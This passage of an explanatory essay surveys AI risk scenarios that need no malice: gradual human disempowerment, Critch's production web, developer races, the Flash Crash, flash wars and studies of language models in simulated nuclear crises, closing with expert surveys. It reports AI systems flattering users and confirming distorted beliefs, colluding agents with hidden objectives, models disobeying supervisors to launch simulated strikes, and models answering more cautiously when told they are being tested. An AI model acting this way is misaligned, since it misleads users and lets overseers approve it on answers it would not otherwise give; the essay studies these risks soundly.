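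People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. A government that lets its population starve soon has nobody to grow food, pay taxes or fight. Kulveit and colleagues think much of people's influence over these systems comes from this dependence, and that AI could remove it. The dependence is easy to overlook because no modern society has been without it.

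Companies replace workers with AI when it is cheaper or better, and later replace managers for the same reason. A company that refuses may lose to a rival that doesn't. Wages are most people's main source of spending money, and companies decide what to make based on what people buy. As wages shrink, people have less say over what the economy produces, and threatening to strike no longer works. Politicians then have less reason to listen to workers, while companies have more money to spend on lobbying and on media that favour further automation.

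Culture has had a different safeguard. Beliefs that stopped their followers from working or raising children tended to die out with those followers. If machines do the work and also produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship, harmful beliefs can spread even when their followers stop working or raising children. Voters and customers can demand a correction only if they recognise that something is wrong, so damage to culture also weakens control over the state and the economy.

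In government, politicians first ask AI which laws to pass, then use it to help write them, and finally rely on it to learn what the law is. Human involvement starts to look slow and insecure. A state that is funded by taxes on AI companies and can police its citizens with machines doesn't need those citizens' money or cooperation. It could then neglect the labour laws, property rights and free press that let people defend themselves in the other two areas.

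Because of these links, experts may each overlook the problem. A reader discussing *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* says experts tend to assume that the solution will come from a part of society outside their own speciality. For example, an economist might expect the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist might expect a well-informed public to insist on it.

Another reader in that discussion asks why this hasn't already happened to people, since rich societies support many pensioners, disabled people and others who contribute little or nothing to the economy. One reply is that the people who do contribute care about them, which would not help if hardly anybody contributed. Another gives the example of countries that live on natural resources, where a ruler whose income comes from a gold mine near a port has little need for schools and hospitals. Resource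 wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it still needs its people to run the country, so it has never lost that safeguard entirely.

### A worked illustration

The following invented numbers are for a country that taxes all income at 30%, before and after twenty years of automation. Some of its companies are run entirely by AI systems, and the law lets those companies own themselves.

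| | Before | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital that people own | 40 | 90 |
| Income from capital that AI-run companies own | 0 | 180 |
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Share of revenue that comes from AI-owned capital | 0% | 60% |

People's combined income has risen from 100 to 120, but those who live on wages earn half as much as before. At the start, a general strike would have cost the government 60% of its revenue at once, and most of the rest soon afterwards, because capital earned little without workers. Twenty years later, the same strike would cost it 10%.

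Suppose the voters elect a party that promises to tax AI-owned capital at 50% and share out the proceeds. If nothing else changed, this would raise another 36, which is more than all the wages people have lost. But the companies threaten to move abroad. If more than 40% of their capital left, the higher rate would bring in less than the old one. A finance minister who believed the threat would advise against the new tax, even though the country could easily afford to support everyone. Other countries could remove the threat by agreeing to charge the same rate, but the companies would have good reason to spend money to prevent that.

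The example depends heavily on the assumption that AI-run companies own their capital. If human shareholders owned it instead, people would keep all the income, although perhaps very few people would get most of it.

### Would people still own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, focuses its criticism on whether wealth would pass from humans to AIs. The notes argue that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running a copy. Governments can tax anything AIs earn above that at over 50%. The notes also question whether competition favours letting AIs own wealth, since an investor who keeps a fortune and lets an AI manage it unsupervised can compete just as well as one who gives the fortune to the AI.

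A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that shareholders already know very little about what their companies do, yet still receive most of the surplus. The critic asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning on the slogan "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that owning an AI is different from controlling it. He expects anyone who insists on approving an AI's decisions to lose to someone who lets it act alone, and he thinks many people will deliberately make their AIs independent. The economist Tyler Cowen had objected that humans were never in control, and that AIs in different countries were unlikely to collude against them. Mowshowitz answers that the paper's argument doesn't involve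 collusion by AIs. If anything, he says, people would have to collude against the AIs to keep any influence, and he expects them to find that very hard. He is less convinced by what the paper says about taxes, because he thinks ordinary people get what little influence they have mainly from their ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work.

The ownership objection seems right as long as the law protects human property and AI managers are honest. Rich people with truthful advisers could keep getting what they wanted. Anyone arguing that everybody would lose control therefore has to explain how at least one of these conditions would fail. One of the paper's co-authors expects AI rights to be the most important of the disputed assumptions, and the first to break down. Salib and Goldstein propose letting capable AIs own property so that they have less reason to fight people, but the same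 reform could make a slow loss of control more likely.

If the objection holds, the likely result is that a small number of owners, executives and officials keep real power and everybody else loses it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though developers have solved alignment, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For most people, losing their influence to a few hundred other humans might be little different from losing it to machines. But humanity would still have some influence over its future, and those few hundred could in principle decide to share that influence. They might never have planned to take power, unlike the leaders of a coup.

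In Chin's version of the scenario, displaced workers end up unable to afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy would therefore have to come after AI systems are in use, through policies that keep people fed and housed. These policies could prevent great suffering without restoring anyone's influence, because a government that pays people an income could threaten to stop the payments.

### Would an honest AI warn its user?

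It seems odd that AIs which faithfully served people would never tell them where things were heading. The strongest version of this objection in the LessWrong discussion is that shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power. They will therefore ask their AIs what a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead to, and reject it if the answer is that humans will lose control.

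A co-author of the paper called this a good objection and acknowledged that the paper had not directly addressed it. He thought the answer depended on how hard it would be for people to coordinate. If it was hard, they "might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". David Duvenaud, another co-author, similarly argues in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition can produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned. An AI might warn each of two rival companies that automating its board will end badly for humanity. Both could believe the warning and still automate, because the one that waited would go bankrupt first.

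People may also prefer not to hear the warning. One participant in the discussion proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that satisfies foolish preferences will not make its user wiser. An AI that does its job in this narrow sense will reassure a user who wants reassurance. Warning only some of the people in charge might not be enough, because the race continues if half of them let their AIs negotiate a treaty on oversight and the other half think it is a stupid idea.

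*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful, because few people would need to agree. Two countries and a handful of companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AIs could help them reach and enforce agreements. This is a good reason to doubt that those leaders would lose control by accident. It is much less reassuring for everyone else, because coordination is easiest when power is already concentrated.

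The same notes then try to build the best case for the paper, which turns out to be more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for customers. The most competitive AIs are slightly misaligned, though none seeks power. People who use these AIs get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as that AIs deserve to pursue their own projects or that nobody should care what happens in 20 years. They choose AIs that play down the danger, and they treat other people's warnings as attacks on their status. A cautious minority keeps its investments, but its share of the world's wealth continues to shrink.

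The notes identify a weak point in that version. It requires AI to stay moderately misaligned for years while millions of AI systems work on alignment. Systems that are good enough should make their successors better aligned, while systems bad enough to sabotage the work would turn the scenario into an ordinary takeover. Moderate misalignment might still last if developers stopped trying to fix it because their customers preferred the flattering models.

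### Why could people not reverse it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a slow loss of control less urgent than a takeover, mainly because people should have time to react. It argues that by the time the danger is serious, people will understand it much better than they do now and will have powerful AI to help. However, Mowshowitz reports Benjamin Todd's estimate that the whole process could take five to ten years, and he thinks people might pass the point of no return even sooner.

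Each step may also make reversal harder. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* imagines a company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. It also imagines government officials who don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. In the invented country, AI-owned companies earn 180 of the total income of 300, so shutting them down would cut that income by at least 60%. The Great Depression reduced American output by a little over a quarter. A society could decide to accept a loss of 60% or more, but it would need to be very sure of its reasons.

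Christiano went further in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them if they tried to change it. He said that almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs as people, would not want the changes rolled back. At that point the loss of control is permanent for much the same reason as after a takeover, which is that people face opponents stronger than they are.

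In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives the most thorough criticism of the sociological side of the argument. He objects that gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the people in them slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Real people act on what they expect. For example, bank customers who hear that their bank is about to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take over could create mass movements, political splits and open conflict before any AI is capable of taking over. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

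This criticism makes an uninterrupted slide into powerlessness much less believable. It doesn't show that people would win, since a rebellion can fail and a government at war may automate faster than in peacetime. Jedlička argues only that the scenarios leave out some possible futures, including some with reversals. *What failure looks like* does mention popular movements for reform, but Christiano expects them to be poorly directed.

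Other sceptics doubt that Christiano's two stories describe an existential catastrophe. They argue that each AI would run only a small part of the world, have its own goals and start work at a different time, so failures would be scattered and people could correct them one by one. If the AI in charge of a factory poisoned the air, an AI journalist would expose it and an AI policymaker would write new rules. Isolated communities that hardly use technology would survive any number of malfunctions.

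Defenders of the stories answer that this describes only the early years. Later, AIs would also run the press and the government, and they would settle issues such as air pollution by bargaining among themselves. Human wishes would count only if some of the AIs cared about them. Competition among AIs with different goals would then do little to protect people, just as competition among logging companies does little to protect orangutans.

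The sceptics have the better argument about extinction through malfunctions, because malfunctions would leave many survivors. But in the measurement story people survive and lose their influence, so showing that people would survive doesn't rule it out. It matters more whether the AI journalist and the AI policymaker would still be working for people, which the sceptics assume. Extinction would require further steps, which an uncontrolled machine industry could carry out.

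### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about individuals. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, and for users who left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

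Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

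In one group of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Other users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, including the emojis, and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later regretted messages the AI had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that users had acted against their own values. They think these figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

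The approval ratings are the most relevant result for Christiano's measurement story. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A developer who trains a model to earn approval could therefore make such conversations more common without meaning to. They became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the increase may only reflect a change in who leaves feedback.

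None of this measures the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A man who lets Claude write his love letters still has his job, his savings and his vote, and a clear-headed person could live in a society where people have no influence. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, suggest that the two problems could be connected because teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone. If the teams' work expresses values that differ slightly from those of their human members, important institutions could drift away from human values. The conversations don't test that idea, but they do show that some people hand over personal decisions without any competitive pressure.

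### What job figures can show

In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author summarized the paper as a claim about what would happen after "a sustained period of technological unemployment" if there were no breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation, so unemployment figures are an obvious place to look for early signs.

Low unemployment would be fairly good evidence that AI had not yet made human labour unnecessary, but much weaker evidence about who makes the decisions. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work and can't find it, so it leaves out anyone who has given up. It would also stay the same if every manager kept a job but only approved an AI's decisions. Wages could shrink as a share of national income for years while unemployment remained low.

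A jump in unemployment would not prove the theory either, because people without jobs can still vote. Americans responded to the mass unemployment of the 1930s by electing a government that introduced unemployment insurance and Social Security. But employers and armies still needed those voters, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that such corrections will get harder once nobody does. A more direct test would be to track the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work, and check whether governments that depend less on it become less responsive to voters. Researchers could also record how often a company or ministry tries to overrule an AI system it relies on, and how often it succeeds, which would be harder but at least as useful.

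## What can go wrong when every AI does its job?

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let software set the price of a textbook about flies. One program set its price just below the other seller's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first. Each followed a sensible rule, but together they pushed the book above $23 million before anybody noticed. Some researchers fear that AI systems could cause a catastrophe in the same way, with each serving its owner well enough but all of them together doing great harm.

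### The production web

In 2021, Andrew Critch told a detailed story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins with software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and companies that let it do so negotiate faster and produce more cheaply than the rest. Soon, automated companies in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing can buy everything they need from one another. Critch calls this network a production web.

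People benefit greatly at first. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until people can no longer survive.

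Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies' payments, and countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. The ending stays the same, so he blames competitive pressure to produce rather than any particular company or AI.

He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues if somebody interferes with a participant and doesn't depend on who does which part. When a group of friends walks to a restaurant, for example, it doesn't matter who walks in front, and if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, explains that looking at roles, such as producer and consumer, is more useful than looking at what particular firms do. If a government closed the most harmful company in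 the production web, a competitor would probably take over its customers.

It isn't clear that every AI in this story is doing its job. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are opaque and come from training the software on productive business practices, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. If the AIs served their shareholders, it is hard to see why they would keep building factories while the shareholders ran out of water. People short of water would pay a great deal for it, and a company that can build almost anything could build desalination plants.

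A defender can answer that alignment comes in degrees and that small errors add up. If a company makes 10,000 decisions in a row and each preserves 99.99% of what its owners care about, only about 37% is left at the end, assuming that all the errors point the same way and nobody corrects them. But owners who checked the results now and then would notice the loss long before the 10,000th decision. The scenario therefore needs competition so intense that owners stop checking or can no longer act on what they find.

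### Six ways to cause harm, and which of them need malice

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) places the production web in a wider classification of the ways AI could harm a whole society. It sorts them using up to five questions about the people who create the technology. Is one group accountable for it? Do its creators expect it to have a major impact? Do they expect it to be risky? Do they intend it to harm anyone? Are they acting for a state? The first "no" determines the type of harm, and five "yes" answers mean state weaponisation.

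| Type | Example | Does it need malice? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | The production web | No |
| Bigger than expected | A popular chatbot advises whole groups of friends to get away from stress, and they quit their jobs together | No |
| Worse than expected | An email assistant earns approval by making its users nervous about one another | No |
| Wilful indifference | A company ignores employees who warn that its profitable software harms users | No, but somebody knowingly accepts the harm |
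| Criminal weaponisation | A criminal turns a delivery drone into a bomb | It needs an intention to harm, though the motive may be money |
| State weaponisation | An army uses drones for mass killing | It needs an intention to harm, though the motive may be defence or conquest |

None of the six types requires anyone to want harm for its own sake, and four require no intention to harm. The classification is less informative about how bad each type could get, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the classification doesn't explicitly consider the killing of everyone. It also sorts disasters by the purpose of the technology, which can differ from the cause of the disaster. Even if no state wanted it, a war that began with a false alarm would presumably count as state weaponisation, because states built the weapons to use against enemies.

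### The competitive trap

Companies might see a danger like the production web coming and still not slow down. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between caution (long tests before a release) and speed. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B chooses caution | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses caution | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A chooses speed | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

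If developer B is cautious, developer A gets 4 by speeding and 3 by being cautious. If B speeds, A gets 2 by speeding and 1 by being cautious. So A does better by speeding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both speed and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer wishes anyone harm, and a new chief executive who faced the same payoffs would have the same reason to speed.

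The trap disappears if the payoffs change enough:

- **Liability.** If speeding costs a developer more than 1 on average in damages, caution becomes the better choice whatever the other does. This works best for moderate harms, since a court can't collect the full cost of a disaster from a bankrupt company, or anything at all after human extinction.
- **Verified agreements.** Suppose both promise to be cautious, and a developer caught breaking the promise pays a penalty of 5. Caution is better if inspectors catch more than one violation in five. If they catch none, the promise changes nothing for a developer who cares only about its payoff.
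- **Repeated dealings.** If each developer stays cautious until the other speeds, and then speeds for ever, caution pays as long as the chance of another round is above one half. That may not help if one developer could win the whole market, or a decisive advantage, in a single round.
- **Shared danger.** If a developer thinks its own reckless AI might ruin it too, beating a cautious rival may be worth only 2.5 instead of 4. It will then prefer caution as long as it trusts the other to be cautious, so evidence about what the other is doing may be enough.

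Critch mentions policy research that found companies in some industries racing towards higher standards rather than lower ones. Airlines, for instance, have good reason to compete on safety because passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash. AI developers would face similar pressure to prevent harms that their own customers could see, but much less to prevent harms that fall on everyone else or come years later.

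### The Flash Crash

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a real example of harm from interacting algorithms. That afternoon, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster. As prices fell, other firms' systems stopped trading, which left hardly any buyers. A few shares traded for a cent, and others for $100,000.

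Then the futures exchange's safety software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most share prices recovered within about 15 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of the strangest trades.

Critch and Russell treat the crash as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. They warn that as AI becomes more powerful and widespread, people might not always be able to reverse such damage. The crash is good evidence for the first claim, since programs from many companies produced a result that none of their owners wanted. But it is poor evidence that such harm could be catastrophic, because the market recovered within the hour, with much of the recovery due to a simple automatic safeguard. American regulators later extended automatic trading pauses to individual shares.

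Still, some of the reasons for the recovery apply only to markets. An exchange can stop every program at once and cancel completed trades. The companies whose shares collapsed still had the same factories and customers. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and a production web would have no central exchange to pause it. If people depended on it for food, even a short pause could be dangerous.

### When AI agents work together

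The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Today's AI agents can plan, talk to each other and divide up work, so they can fail together in more ways. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of agents, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the risks.

Miscoordination means that agents with a common task get in each other's way or leave part of it undone. *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems* describes research by Mert Cemri and colleagues, who sorted the failures of such teams into problems with specifying the task, coordinating and checking the result. *When Agents Collude* (2026) cites evidence that a single agent can match or beat a team on multi-step reasoning questions if both are allowed the same amount of thinking. This is a reason to doubt that a network of limited agents will become generally intelligent merely because companies connect them.

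Agents that are too alike can fail together, just as safeguards with a shared weakness can. The Gradient Institute warns that such a failure is hard to spot because the operator sees several agents reach the same answer with high confidence, which looks just like a successful check.

Collusion is secret cooperation against somebody else's interests. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports 2024 research which found that agents prefer to collude when this helps them reach their main objectives and the penalty for being found out is low. The two developers face a similar calculation when deciding whether to break an agreement, so better inspection and higher penalties should help deter them too.

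Some of this research, however, is about AIs that are not doing their jobs. *Colosseum* studies agents that should be cooperating on a common task but may have hidden objectives, for instance ones left by training. An agent with such an objective is misaligned in the usual sense. A better example of collusion without misalignment would be two shops' pricing agents that learn to keep prices high, since both would be serving their owners while customers paid more. OpenAI's swarm, the most striking case so far of agents acting together against outsiders, is closer to the hidden-objective kind, because nobody had asked for the attacks.

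*When Agents Collude* adds that groups of agents behave differently depending on whether they work in sequence, under a central agent or without one. Testing one arrangement may therefore be little help in predicting how another will behave, even if the models are the same. These studies show that testing each AI separately isn't enough, but not that groups of agents drift towards catastrophe. Most of the failures are on the scale of a ruined report or purchase.

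### How a war could start by mistake

Conflict is the most dangerous of the three risks if the agents work for armed forces. In a story that Critch calls a "flash war", two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. A system then malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. The story has two versions, and everyone dies in both. In one, the computers retaliate automatically. In the other, officers watch the system's reports but follow their government's public instructions to retaliate.

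A software fault starts this war, but the policy of meeting threats with threats makes the fault fatal. Putting a person in the loop doesn't help if that person has no other information and isn't allowed to wait.

Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. An officer who knows this should be very reluctant to believe an alarm without other evidence.

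On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had only minutes to decide, and faster weapons and automated responses could leave a future officer with even less time. But a country that waits may lose its own weapons to a real attack, so each side has a reason to let machines decide faster, which puts both in the same trap as the two developers.

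AI can make a war more likely without controlling any weapon. It could summarise an unclear radar reading as a probable attack, or advise each of two rival governments that a threat would make the other back down. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that human strategists already use such models for advice.

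### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They chose their actions at the same time, from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

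King's College London summarises the result as tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The table shows, for each model, the share of its games in which it crossed each of three thresholds.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

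No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing badly. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. A test without time pressure would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was. It rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches.

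The figures for all-out war include simulated accidents. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe, but never with a milder one. Two of the three all-out wars began this way, and they account for all of GPT-5.2's 14%. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, and only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

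The design of the game may also explain much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a similar game they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their AI players, which set their own aims and could propose any move, found peaceful ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. Their result isn't very reassuring about real use, though, because a government that asks for military advice will usually say what it wants to achieve.

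Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suspect that training data shaped how the models behaved in these games. Much of the public writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and much less is about how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie add that the games reveal how models behave but offer little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. That is a fair limit on Payne's study, but model behaviour still matters if leaders take advice from models.

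*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, asked eight models directly for advice in 151 expert-written scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons; the highest rate was 1.9%. But the share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. That share averaged 31% when the models were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States.

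The answers were also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once couldn't know this. Gemini was the most consistent model and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, so consistency doesn't make a model safe. Jensen and colleagues caution that multiple-choice questions leave out options such as private talks, and that they have no answers from human experts for comparison. The low rate of nuclear use makes Payne's results look like a poor guide to what models recommend in general, though his games put the models under much more pressure.

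Other small changes have large effects. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model gave a lower rating.

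The sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of winning mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths mattered most for 12 when it was included. Chupilkin doesn't take this as proof that the models were deceiving anyone, and his sentence is much blunter than the clues in most tests. But the result suggests that a defence ministry could approve a model based on answers the model wouldn't give in an ordinary briefing.

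Disobedience is another possible problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. But a model that disobeys isn't doing its job, and mistaken advice can start a war even if every model obeys.

### What the United States and China have agreed

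The US and Chinese governments have begun to address the danger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who gave this account, counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

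The agreement would rule out a flash war in which computers retaliate by themselves. It wouldn't necessarily rule out the version with officers, since a person who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is still involved in the decision. Much depends on whether that person has enough time, independent information and the authority to refuse.

Better communication could help in both versions, because a leader seeing an alarm could ask the other side about it. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds that their armed forces were to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A channel is useful in a flash war only if somebody answers within minutes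 and the side that asked believes the answer.

### How much AI do these scenarios need?

| Scenario | Capability it needs | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Market crash | Simple trading programs | Large losses, usually recoverable |
| Race between developers | Whatever AI they are competing to build | Less careful AI, which makes other scenarios more likely |
| War by mistake | Warning systems or advice that leaders trust, and existing weapons | Billions of deaths, possibly the collapse of civilisation |
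| Production web | Machines that can run and repair nearly all of industry | Permanent disempowerment, and possibly extinction |

War requires the least capable AI relative to the harm it could do, because nuclear weapons already supply the destructive power. A fairly ordinary system could contribute to a disaster by being wrong at a bad moment. Critch's flash war kills everyone, but RAND's analysis suggests that even a full nuclear exchange would leave survivors. Critch also imagines a slow war in which each side keeps building robots to hunt the other's citizens until nobody is left. That could cause extinction, but it requires two governments that intend mass killing and never stop, so it no longer counts as a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

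The production web could cause human extinction without anyone intending to kill, but it would require far more capable machines. People would also have to fail to coordinate for years, first while they could still regulate the companies with little sacrifice, and later when shutting them down would cause great hardship. Critch and Russell think that even in the best case, a late shutdown would bring decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. No company would have to be omnipotent, because the companies would gain their power from trading with each other and from people's dependence on their products.

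## How do researchers divide the risk among these scenarios?

A scenario can work without malice, omnipotence or a single accident and still be very unlikely. A war that starts with a false alarm requires less of AI than a takeover does, but we can't infer from that how often leaders will believe a false alarm. Nobody can estimate such risks by counting past cases, so researchers have mostly asked experts for guesses.

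### The 2021 survey

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in 2021, and 75 of them (56%) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide 100% among six options for what had caused it: a superintelligence that takes over, Christiano's story about influence-seeking systems, his story about badly chosen targets, a war, deliberate misuse, and "other".

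The superintelligence option is close to the picture critics object to. It describes a single AI with goals "hostile to humanity" that quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination", although hostile goals need not involve malice. Its median share was no higher than the others. The five specific scenarios all had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%. The medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for one option, and a few people gave very high answers.

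A researcher might put the total risk at 10% and attribute a tenth of it to the superintelligence scenario. If Pinker convinced her that such a superintelligence could not exist, and she changed nothing else, her total would fall only to 9%.

Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. Every option received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 77% of respondents gave at least one option 5% or less. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the option. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

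Respondents still assigned much of the risk to misaligned AI. The median respondent gave the superintelligence scenario and Christiano's two stories a combined share of 50%. But 69% said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than they did in their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that some of them may simply have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

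The survey used a very broad definition of existential catastrophe. It included any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, so it could cover a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The researchers agreed with a reader that respondents might not have understood this. The survey also predates the detailed accounts of AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, both from 2025. It is useful as a record of what specialists thought in 2021, and the large share they gave to "other" suggests they already found the list of scenarios incomplete.

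### Forecasts from 2026

More recent surveys tend to ask about total risk or about smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Most of these causes don't require a machine with hostile goals.

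The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table gives the experts' median estimates under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
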